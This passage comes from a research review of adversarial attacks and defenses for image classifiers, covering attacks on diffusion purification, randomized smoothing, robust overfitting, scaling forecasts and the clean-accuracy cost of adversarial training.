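Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure are harder to test than any of these. Kang and colleagues list three obstacles. The gradient must pass back through hundreds of denoising steps, each of which runs a deep network, and may shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Storing everything that backpropagation needs takes too much memory. The purifier also adds random noise throughout.

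Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem by solving a second differential equation backward through the purification, which only estimates the gradient. They measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by running AutoAttack with this estimate on 512 images, with a 28-layer wide ResNet as the classifier.

DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, stores only the image from each step and recomputes the rest one step at a time when computing the gradient, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. It also adds a second loss that compares the image as noise is added with the image as noise is removed, at several noise levels, and pushes the two apart. This gives the attacker a usable signal from the middle of the process, so the attack doesn't rely entirely on a gradient passed back through every step.

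DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88% in the same setting. At half the budget, it lowered accuracy from 82.81% to 71.88%, and with an l2 budget of 0.5, from 78.58% to 64.06%. Two gradient-free attacks, including Square Attack, had left accuracy at about 83% at 8/255. Defenders often cite such attacks as a check against gradient masking, but these two were far too weak to reveal DiffPure's vulnerability.

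Lee and Kim reached nearly the same figure in 2023 with a simpler method, PGD with EOT and gradients through the full purification process. Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that Lee and Kim estimated DiffPure's robust accuracy at 46.84%. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of averaging over random runs. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 69.04% when each step used one run and 55.96% when each step averaged ten. Twenty steps is a short attack, which may explain why their lower figure is still above Lee and Kim's.

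The lowest score comes from the attack in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025), which uses a different kind of perturbation. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a diffusion model is unlikely to treat as noise. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) ran this attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 steps and averaging 20 runs, and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model got every image wrong.

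| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Limit on the perturbation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with estimated gradients | l-infinity, 8/255 | 70.64% |
| PGD, 20 steps, average of 10 runs | l-infinity, 8/255 | 55.96% |
| DiffAttack | l-infinity, 8/255 | 46.88% |
| PGD with EOT, by Lee and Kim | l-infinity, 8/255 | 46.84% |
| DiffBreak, low-frequency attack | perceptual distance | 0.0% |

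The last row is not comparable with the others because DiffBreak doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. It instead limits LPIPS, a perceptual distance that measures how differently a neural network responds to two images. The 0% is strong evidence against relying on DiffPure where an attacker can make any change that looks natural, but the best estimate of DiffPure's accuracy when pixel changes are limited to 8/255 remains about 47%. Adversarially trained networks have passed 70% under AutoAttack at the same pixel limit.

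### How much of the protection is randomness

Averaging lowers DiffPure's score so much that Liu and colleagues tested how far its robustness depends on randomness. They gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use, and compared a purifier that adds noise only at the start with one that also adds fresh noise while denoising. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the first purifier lost almost all its robustness, but the second kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the later noise. If the starting noise worked by drowning out the perturbation, as Nie and colleagues had argued, both purifiers should have reacted alike.

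Liu and Wei ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a purifier that had about 86% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the purifier's random numbers. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5% when the attacker knew them.

This happens because each set of random numbers makes the purifier behave almost like a different defense. Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.08 between the best perturbations for two different sets. EOT attacks an average over many sets, but each image is purified with just one, and the perturbation from EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for a particular set.

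Liu and Wei seem too harsh in counting only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and the rest as gradient masking. An attacker cannot know random numbers that the defender has not drawn yet, so 23.7% is closer to a floor than to an estimate of robustness against a real attacker. The ordinary test overstates robustness because it purifies each adversarial example only once. An example that fools the classifier in 40% of runs will usually be counted as a success for the defense, but an attacker who submits it five times has a 92% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. The defender can purify each image many times and take a vote, but this takes many times the computation and gives the attacker a more predictable target.

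### Purified images are not restored images

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, although it is usually described as bringing them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The largest change to any one color value grew from 0.03 to 0.32 of the full range, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

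Purification still does something useful. With its random numbers fixed, the purifier sends all the images in a small neighborhood to nearly the same place. That place is the purified version of the clean image, which may be some distance from the clean image itself. Liu and Wei measured this with a compression rate,

CR = ‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where η is a small random change to the image x. At a rate of 0.2, two images that differ slightly are only a fifth as far apart after purification. When the purifier added and removed noise over 10 steps, the rate was 0.55 and only 0.1% of images withstood an attacker who knew the random numbers. At 150 steps the rate was 0.20 and robust accuracy 35.3%. The relation held across several kinds of diffusion sampling, which suggests that shrinking differences is what makes a purifier robust once randomness is out of the picture.

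In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in other purifiers. They added several patterns of random noise to each image, moving every value up or down by 16/255, and recorded how the purified output changed. A purifier that reversed perturbations would give nearly the same output each time. The output did stay nearly the same at some locations, but at more locations it shifted in one constant direction whether the noise had raised or lowered the value there. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and more often suppress or redirect it. The evidence is mainly visual, and random noise may not represent an attack well, but the finding is consistent with the distances that Liu and Wei measured.

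The maps also showed that different purifiers stay sensitive in many of the same places, which gives an attacker a way around a secret purifier. Wang and colleagues built perturbations against a simplified diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using 40 steps of PGD and averaging five runs. They then tested the perturbed images, unchanged, on eight other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. The test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

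| Purifier | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | PGD through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (mean filter) | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |

The figures are the share of images the system misclassified, including a few it got wrong even without an attack. Under the last attack, the system misclassified 79.5% of images on average across the eight purifiers.

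DiffPure looks excellent in the first two columns because neither attack models it accurately. The simplest form of BPDA assumes that the purifier's output is close to its input. This is reasonable for a blur, but a diffusion purifier makes large changes even to clean images. The last column is worrying for a grey-box defender because the attacker knew the classifier but had no access to DiffPure, and still defeated the system on well over half the images.

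### Newer purifiers and the case for realism

Some recent purifiers do without the single pass of adding and removing noise. TARO, the method of Wesego and Rooshenas, adjusts the image in many small steps. At each step it makes one copy of the current image with a little noise and another with a lot, and denoises both. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse version, u_c, that has lost most of the attacker's pattern along with some real detail. The lightly noised copy gives a finer version, u_f. TARO then moves the image toward

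u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

With γ at 1.5, a pixel that is 100 in the coarse version and 110 in the fine one gets a target of 115. The target deliberately overshoots the fine value to restore detail that the coarse version smoothed away. Raising γ to 3 lowered robust accuracy by more than 30 points, probably because it also amplified the remaining perturbation.

A simplified attack apparently made TARO, Wesego and Rooshenas's purification defense, look much more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 93.41% accuracy on clean images and 88.27% under 20-step PGD with EOT, which would put TARO well ahead of the best adversarially trained network. That attack approximated the whole purification by a single step. When they ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images, accuracy was 71.09%, with a standard error of about four points.

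In Wesego and Rooshenas's 20-step test, TARO scored only 69.21% with an l2 budget of 0.5, which was lower than its score with the l-infinity budget. Every earlier purifier in the comparison did better with the l2 budget. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that smooth, spread-out changes are harder for TARO to correct. The l-infinity attack may also have been too weak.

A second version of TARO adds a network trained to recognize adversarial perturbations. It kept 87.50% accuracy in the full AutoAttack test on 128 images and 90.10% against DiffBreak's low-frequency attack on 64 images. These are the best results so far against the attacks on diffusion purification, but the extra network sacrifices some of the independence from particular attacks that made purification attractive. TARO's developers ran all the tests themselves, and DiffPure also seemed robust until other people attacked it.

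Wesego and Rooshenas show how easily such a test can go wrong. CLIPure, a purifier published in 2025, also improves the image step by step, using gradients of its own. An attacker must therefore compute how those gradients change with the input, but PyTorch, the usual software, discards the information needed for this unless the programmer turns on a setting to keep it. The original evaluation left that setting off and reported 91.1% and 88.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for two versions of CLIPure on CIFAR-10. With the setting on, both versions scored 0.0%.

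Räber and colleagues make a more general case for purification, arguing that images with realistic detail are harder to attack. A similar hope motivates super-resolution defenses. Their main evidence comes from CRDR, a compression network with an adjustable level of realism. The low setting leaves a lawn or a tree rather smooth, while the high setting adds invented but plausible grass or leaves. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs at 4/255, with ResNet-50 as the classifier.

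| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Part of the gap arises because realism also raises clean accuracy. But of the images that the classifier gets right without an attack, about 31% are still classified correctly after 400 attack steps at high realism, compared with 17% at low realism, so realism does seem to improve robustness. Räber and colleagues also tried several kinds of BPDA on CRDR, and none did much better than the true gradient at this budget, so CRDR probably doesn't mask gradients as badly as Hyperprior does. Still, at both realism settings, the loss varied about six times as much around an image with CRDR as without it, and this unevenness is itself a mild form of gradient masking.

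The protection is modest. Räber and colleagues compare CRDR's 35.88% with 33.20% for an adversarially trained classifier, but both figures come from ten-step attacks. The longer attack cuts CRDR's score nearly in half, a much larger drop than longer attacks usually cause in adversarially trained networks.

### When a denoiser weakens a robust classifier

Even if purification and adversarial training each help a little, combining them can reduce robustness. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put three trained denoisers, including the one by Liao and colleagues, in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. When the attacker computed gradients through the whole system, adding a denoiser could make it markedly less robust than the classifier alone.

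An adversarially trained classifier is trained to withstand changes up to a fixed size, say 8/255. A denoiser is also a neural network that can be attacked, and an attacker may find an 8/255 change to its input that alters its output by 20/255. The classifier then receives a larger perturbation than any it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in attacked images, whose average l1 distance from the clean originals (the sum of the absolute changes) rose from 7.51 before denoising to 18.68 after it.

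They trace part of the problem to the denoisers' training data, which contained only attacks on the classifier. Retraining on attacks against the complete system made the denoisers more robust but did not fully solve the problem. Their own method trains the denoiser to keep its output stable under attack, which amounts to adversarial training for the denoiser.

Räber and colleagues saw the same problem with CRDR. When they placed its high-realism version in front of 11 leading classifiers from RobustBench, all 11 lost accuracy. The denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues added about three points, but they were part of the network throughout its adversarial training.

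### Proof instead of attacks

All the scores so far are upper bounds. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in its current form in 2019, gives a guarantee instead. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and picks the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so in 2020 Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of one and called the result denoised smoothing.

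Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every color value, and the winning class comes up with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then no perturbation with an l2 norm smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 1.28 for 0.90 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ at 0.5, the guaranteed radius is therefore 0.64 when 90% of the noisy copies agree and 1.16 when 99% do.

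The proof makes no assumptions about the denoiser or the classifier. As in diffusion purification, noisy copies of a clean image and of its attacked version form two clouds, here identical except for a shift by the perturbation δ. Together, the denoiser and classifier are just a rule that assigns a class to each point. The rule most vulnerable to the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and under that rule the winning probability falls from p to

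Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than R, and no other rule loses more. Gradient masking cannot inflate the result, because the calculation uses no gradients. The denoiser serves only to raise p by making the noisy copies easier to classify.

Diffusion models make good denoisers for this purpose. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined a pretrained diffusion model with a large pretrained classifier, without further training. They started from the point in the diffusion process where the noise matched σ and denoised in a single step, since many small steps tend to invent detail. On ImageNet they certified 71.1% accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, with 82.8% clean accuracy. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 54.3% and clean accuracy was 77.1%. At a radius of 3, they were 13.1%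 and 60.0%. Clean accuracy fell because a larger radius needs more noise, which hides more of the picture.

These radii are small compared with the budgets used in the rest of the field. An l2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, changes each value by a third of one 8-bit step. A full l-infinity perturbation of 4/255 has an l2 norm of about 6.1, twelve times as large. The 71.1% therefore provides no guarantee against the attacks that defeated DiffPure.

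More samples would not close the gap. The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, and even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, they could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least about 0.99993. That limits R to 3.8σ, far short of the ten standard deviations that can separate the two clouds in DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting. The guarantee also applies only to a vote over thousands of runs of the denoiser and classifier per image, whereas DiffPure normally purifies an image once.

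## Why adversarially trained classifiers still fail

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. They get about 6% wrong without an attack, so the attack causes errors on roughly another 18%. Researchers have attributed these errors to too few training images, too little computation, and a test on which no classifier could score perfectly. Networks trained against one kind of perturbation also often fail against others, which this score doesn't measure.

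### Too few training images

Adversarial training can make a network resist attacks on its training images without making it resist attacks on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the training images correctly under PGD attack. On test images, it had about 87% clean accuracy but 47% under attack. The network was large enough to fit the attacked training images, so they suspected that 50,000 training images were too few.

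To see whether a better training method could help, they analyzed an artificial problem with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d values:

x = y · θ + σ · g

Here θ is the average example of the first class, with entries of typical size 1. The noise g has a standard deviation of 1 in each value and is scaled by σ, which can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one labeled example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy. Training a classifier to withstand changes of up to ε in every value takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, no learning algorithm does better than guessing.

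Suppose the dimension d is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of the class mean θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 3.7. The simplest classifier takes one labeled example and uses its values as weights. On a new example, the weighted sum favors the right class by 3,072 on average, with a typical random error of about 820, so mistakes are rare. But each weight is mostly noise, which raises the average size of the weights from 1 to about 3.08. An attacker who moves every value by 0.5 in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 0.5 × 3.08 × 3,072 ≈ 4,700, which is enough to reverse most answers. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise. This reduces the average size of the weights to about 1.26 and the attacker's shift to about 1,900, so nearly all the answers stay correct.

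The need for data grows with the square root of d, the number of values in an image. The square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. Because the theorem leaves the constants open, these figures can't be used to calculate how many times more data a real photo collection would need.

The result also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every value is 1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but not if a threshold is first applied to each value. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned such thresholds. The theory shows that a dataset can be large enough for high clean accuracy but too small for robustness, whatever the training method. Because this depends on the data, the theory does not prove that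 CIFAR-10 is too small.

The extra examples need not have labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into two parts, much as TRADES does. They proved that, with enough unlabeled examples, robust learning in the Gaussian problem is almost as easy as ordinary learning. The later gains from synthetic images also support the view that a shortage of data was one limit on robustness.

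### Overfitting and hard examples

People usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because longer training rarely lowers test accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that longer adversarial training can lower accuracy on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on attacked training images. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

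Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It develops more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, and it also affects networks trained with PGD and TRADES. The simplest remedy is early stopping. PGD training stopped at its best point matched the accuracy of about 56.6% that had made TRADES look like a major advance. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of TRADES's lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues therefore came from when training stopped rather than from the new loss. These comparisons slightly overstate the accuracy of both methods because Rice and colleagues chose the stopping points by test accuracy. They also tried weight penalties, data augmentation and networks of different sizes. Only augmentation with unlabeled images did better than early stopping, and only at certain points in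 training.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced the decline to particular images. They ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. After the learning rate fell, an adversarially trained network began to fit the hardest 10,000, and its robust accuracy on test images started to drop at the same time. They then trained networks without some of the images:

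| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The networks are 28-layer wide ResNets, and the attack is A³, an adaptive relative of AutoAttack, at 8/255.

The network seems to memorize the hard images rather than learn from them. Its accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images reached 100% when they were in the training set, but was about zero when they were left out. Giving these images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, while doing the same to the 5,000 easiest lowered it.

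Hard images are useful for ordinary training. A network trained normally on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. But adversarial training on the hardest 10,000 gave only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Lee and colleagues also prove that hard examples reduce robustness, but they assume that such examples contain no robust features, which is already most of the conclusion. Their experiments are more persuasive. They kept the hard images but softened the labels, so that the network was not trained to be certain about them. This raised robust accuracy by about two points, to 54.03%, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. The gain is useful, but its size suggests that hard examples cause only a small part of the remaining errors.

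Memorization explains even less of the failure in networks trained on huge synthetic datasets. In the experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues used to forecast the effect of scale, a network saw almost every image only once, so it had little chance to memorize them. Robust accuracy was still far below clean accuracy.

### How far more scale would go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide ResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They made the images with seven generator settings of different quality, measured by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and theirs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Every network trained on ten-step PGD examples at 8/255 with the TRADES loss. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula that can be written as

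L = A/N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + F)^η

N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and F the FID. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. Neither affects the third, which falls only as the images become more realistic and never goes below E. The formula predicted the losses for two generator settings not used in the fit.

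According to this law, network and dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. Bartoldson and colleagues followed it to train their network, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. But even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people reach about the same level, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match them, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their own best network. Performing 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 high-end AI chips about 3,000 years.

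The forecast for 10³⁰ operations extends far beyond the data. By the paper's count, adversarial training takes about 7,822 operations per weight per image, so the largest run used to fit the law took about 2.5 × 10²⁰, nearly ten orders of magnitude fewer. The plateau also depends partly on the choice of formula, because including a constant term E allows for a floor in the loss from the start. The paper also fits a simpler power law without this term. For 10²⁵ operations on one of the better sets of synthetic images, the simpler law predicts a loss of 0.50, while the two formulas with floors predict 0.61 and 0.63. The claim that progress is slow and takes a lot of compute is therefore much better supported than the exact height of the plateau.

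An earlier study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), also found that robustness did not increase in proportion to model size. The forecast has hardly been tested since it was made. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's 2026 survey, the best, which uses MeanSparse, is only about 1.6 points more robust than the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. That is consistent with the forecast, but the forecast covers only one type of network and one way of training, so it does not rule out gains from better designs.

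Extra computation at inference may also improve robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in models that handle both images and text. But those gains depend on training that prepares the model to follow security instructions, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier would scale.

### Images that no longer match their labels

A plateau below 100% makes sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked images, and the three people later labeled the clean versions. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images, and each person's was at least 21 points lower.

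The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. Most had become ambiguous, but in 39% of the invalid images the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most raters chose the same wrong label as the network.

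| | All attacked images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images explain much of the gap between human accuracy and 100%, but not the gap between human and network accuracy, which is about 17 points in both columns.

The human figures are probably somewhat too high because they assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. AutoAttack also searched for changes that would fool the network, and nobody can run the same search against a person. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau may be partly luck, since the estimate comes from three raters and the plateau from a very long extrapolation.

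The proportion of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Fooling an ordinary classifier usually takes a change that people hardly notice, but fooling a robust one more often requires changing what the picture seems to show. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that when CIFAR-100 attacks at 8/255 fooled a defense that combines predictions at several resolutions, they often changed what people saw as well. The paper supports that defense, but its observation fits the findings of Bartoldson and colleagues.

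A 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues suggests that people would not make most of the remaining errors. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on the pictures designed to target it, with scores from 48.6% to 51.3%. The average over all four had to be 50%, because the two classifiers targeted by each picture always gave opposite answers and every human choice therefore agreed with exactly one of them. One classifier could still have been much closer to human judgment than the others, but none was. Participants agreed with each other far more often, and the majority view of the other participants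 predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Agreement with people did not rise reliably with a classifier's accuracy under PGD. The experiment shows that robust networks still place category boundaries differently from people, but it doesn't directly explain failures within the 8/255 budget because these pictures are far from any training photograph.

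Robust networks can also be insensitive to changes that matter. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images heavily while preserving the classifier's original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, a second recognition model, standing in for human viewers, identified only about 49% of the altered images, and a pilot with five people showed the same tendency. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. Its objective rewards a network for keeping its answer when an image changes slightly, but does not cover when the answer should change.

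### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training checks the classifier's answers only within the budget used in training, so the decision boundary can lie just beyond it. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several l-infinity budgets and tested each version with 20-step PGD:

| Training budget | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
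|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one perturbation budget transfers poorly to others, but their table shows a larger loss when the training budget is too small than when it is too large. Training at 8/255 lowers accuracy by 6.5 points against the smallest attack and does not lower it at 4/255, while training at 1/255 lowers accuracy by more than 22 points against the largest attack. A defender unsure of the attacker's budget therefore has good reason to train for a large one.

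In the same setting, training on a random mixture of attack budgets raised accuracy at 1/255 from 80.27% to 83.78%, compared with training at 8/255 alone, but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 43.10% to 39.21%. Hou and Liu's own method reaches 87.46% at 1/255 and 45.16% at 8/255 by giving the network the attack budget as an extra input, but a real attacker is unlikely to supply that information.

Changing the norm of an attack can reduce accuracy more than changing its budget. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and a common l1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, which lets an attacker move 12 color values across their whole range and leave the other 3,060 unchanged. In adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, no value moves by more than about 3% of the range. *Auto-ART* tested ten *RobustBench* networks for CIFAR-10 under several norms, and their worst-case accuracy averaged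 23.5 points below their l-infinity score.

Rankings of defenses also depend on the attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 defenses and ten ImageNet defenses at many budgets instead of one. When the l2 budget varied, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places in the ranking. When the l-infinity budget varied, all ten ImageNet defenses moved at least two places. The top-ranked defense at 8/255 or 4/255 is therefore not necessarily the best choice against a different attack.

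Adversarial patches differ even more from the training examples. A 48-by-48-pixel patch covers less than 5% of a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, but an attacker can change the pixel values inside it by up to 64 times the usual training budget of 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues warned in 2018 that adversarially trained networks may fail against large changes to background pixels, even when those changes don't confuse a person. Attacks that shift parts of an image can also exceed the pixel budget, and one such attack almost completely defeated the l-infinity-trained network that Nie and colleagues tested.

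A classifier can be trained on several kinds of attack, either by averaging the losses under different norms or by using Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), which chooses, at each step of the attack, the norm that raises the loss most. Researchers usually judge the result by union accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attacks in every norm tested. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm, and is often well below it because different attacks succeed on different images. *Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of the l-infinity and l2 scores, so a high score under one norm can hide a low score under the other.

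Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack tested, remains low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialized subnetworks and selects among them according to the image. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 28.40% under l1 attacks, but its union accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks was 18.23%, so about a tenth of all test images withstood the l1 attack but failed under another norm. MSD had a union accuracy of 15.21%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Robust CurveMoE reached 39.65% and MSD 35.84%. Training on more norms also takes more computation because it requires trying more perturbations for each image.

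A defense that covers three norms still leaves out other changes, such as shifts in shape or color. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including both of these, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness across the attacks had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks. The strongest settings may be harsher than an attacker could use without being noticed.

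## How much clean accuracy each defense costs

Most images a working classifier receives are probably not attacks, so a defense that causes errors on ordinary images can do more harm than the attacks it stops. Papers on adversarial training usually report the defended network's clean accuracy but not the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. Bunzel points out that a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% then cannot tell whether the defense lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

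### Adversarial training compared with ordinary training

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* measures how far the clean accuracy of 186 networks from four *RobustBench* leaderboards falls below that of an ordinary ("vanilla") classifier, meaning one without adversarial training. The gap depends heavily on which ordinary classifier is used. Bunzel compared the networks with the best and median results on Papers with Code, a public record of benchmark scores, and with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

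| Leaderboard | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

The gaps are averages in percentage points. On ImageNet, the gap nearly halves when measured against the median ordinary model instead of the best one. The best is CoCa, a 2022 model that learned from images paired with text and scores 91.00%. The median is 82.60%, but it depends on which results people submitted, and these include scores as low as 38.1% from models that saw only one or a few examples of each class.

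Neither reference isolates the effect of adversarial training. A ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues adversarially trained in 2020 has 64.02% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 27 points below CoCa. But an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.13%, already almost 15 points below CoCa, so only the remaining 12 points can come from the defense. The last column of the table compares networks of the same architecture, which removes the difference between a small old network and a huge new one, so it gives the best estimate of the clean accuracy lost to the defense.

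The gap is still an estimate because Bunzel could not find the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network for every architecture, and substituted a similar network in 94 of 184 cases. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity budget and 13.96 points on CIFAR-100, where only ten exact matches remain. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

Even an exact match doesn't hold the training recipe constant. Bunzel's ImageNet references for standard architectures such as ResNet-50 come from the original recipes, while many of the robust networks were trained with newer ones. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) started from an ordinary ResNet-50 that scored 79.13%, three points above Bunzel's reference. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks also trained on extra data. Both differences raise the defended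 networks' clean accuracy relative to the references, so the true loss of clean accuracy is probably somewhat larger than the last column shows.

An eight-point loss of accuracy raises the error rate by a larger factor on an easy dataset, where ordinary networks make few errors. The typical ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 comparison gets 4% of images wrong, and adversarial training triples that to about 12%. On ImageNet, it raises the average error rate from about 18% to 27%, an increase of about half.

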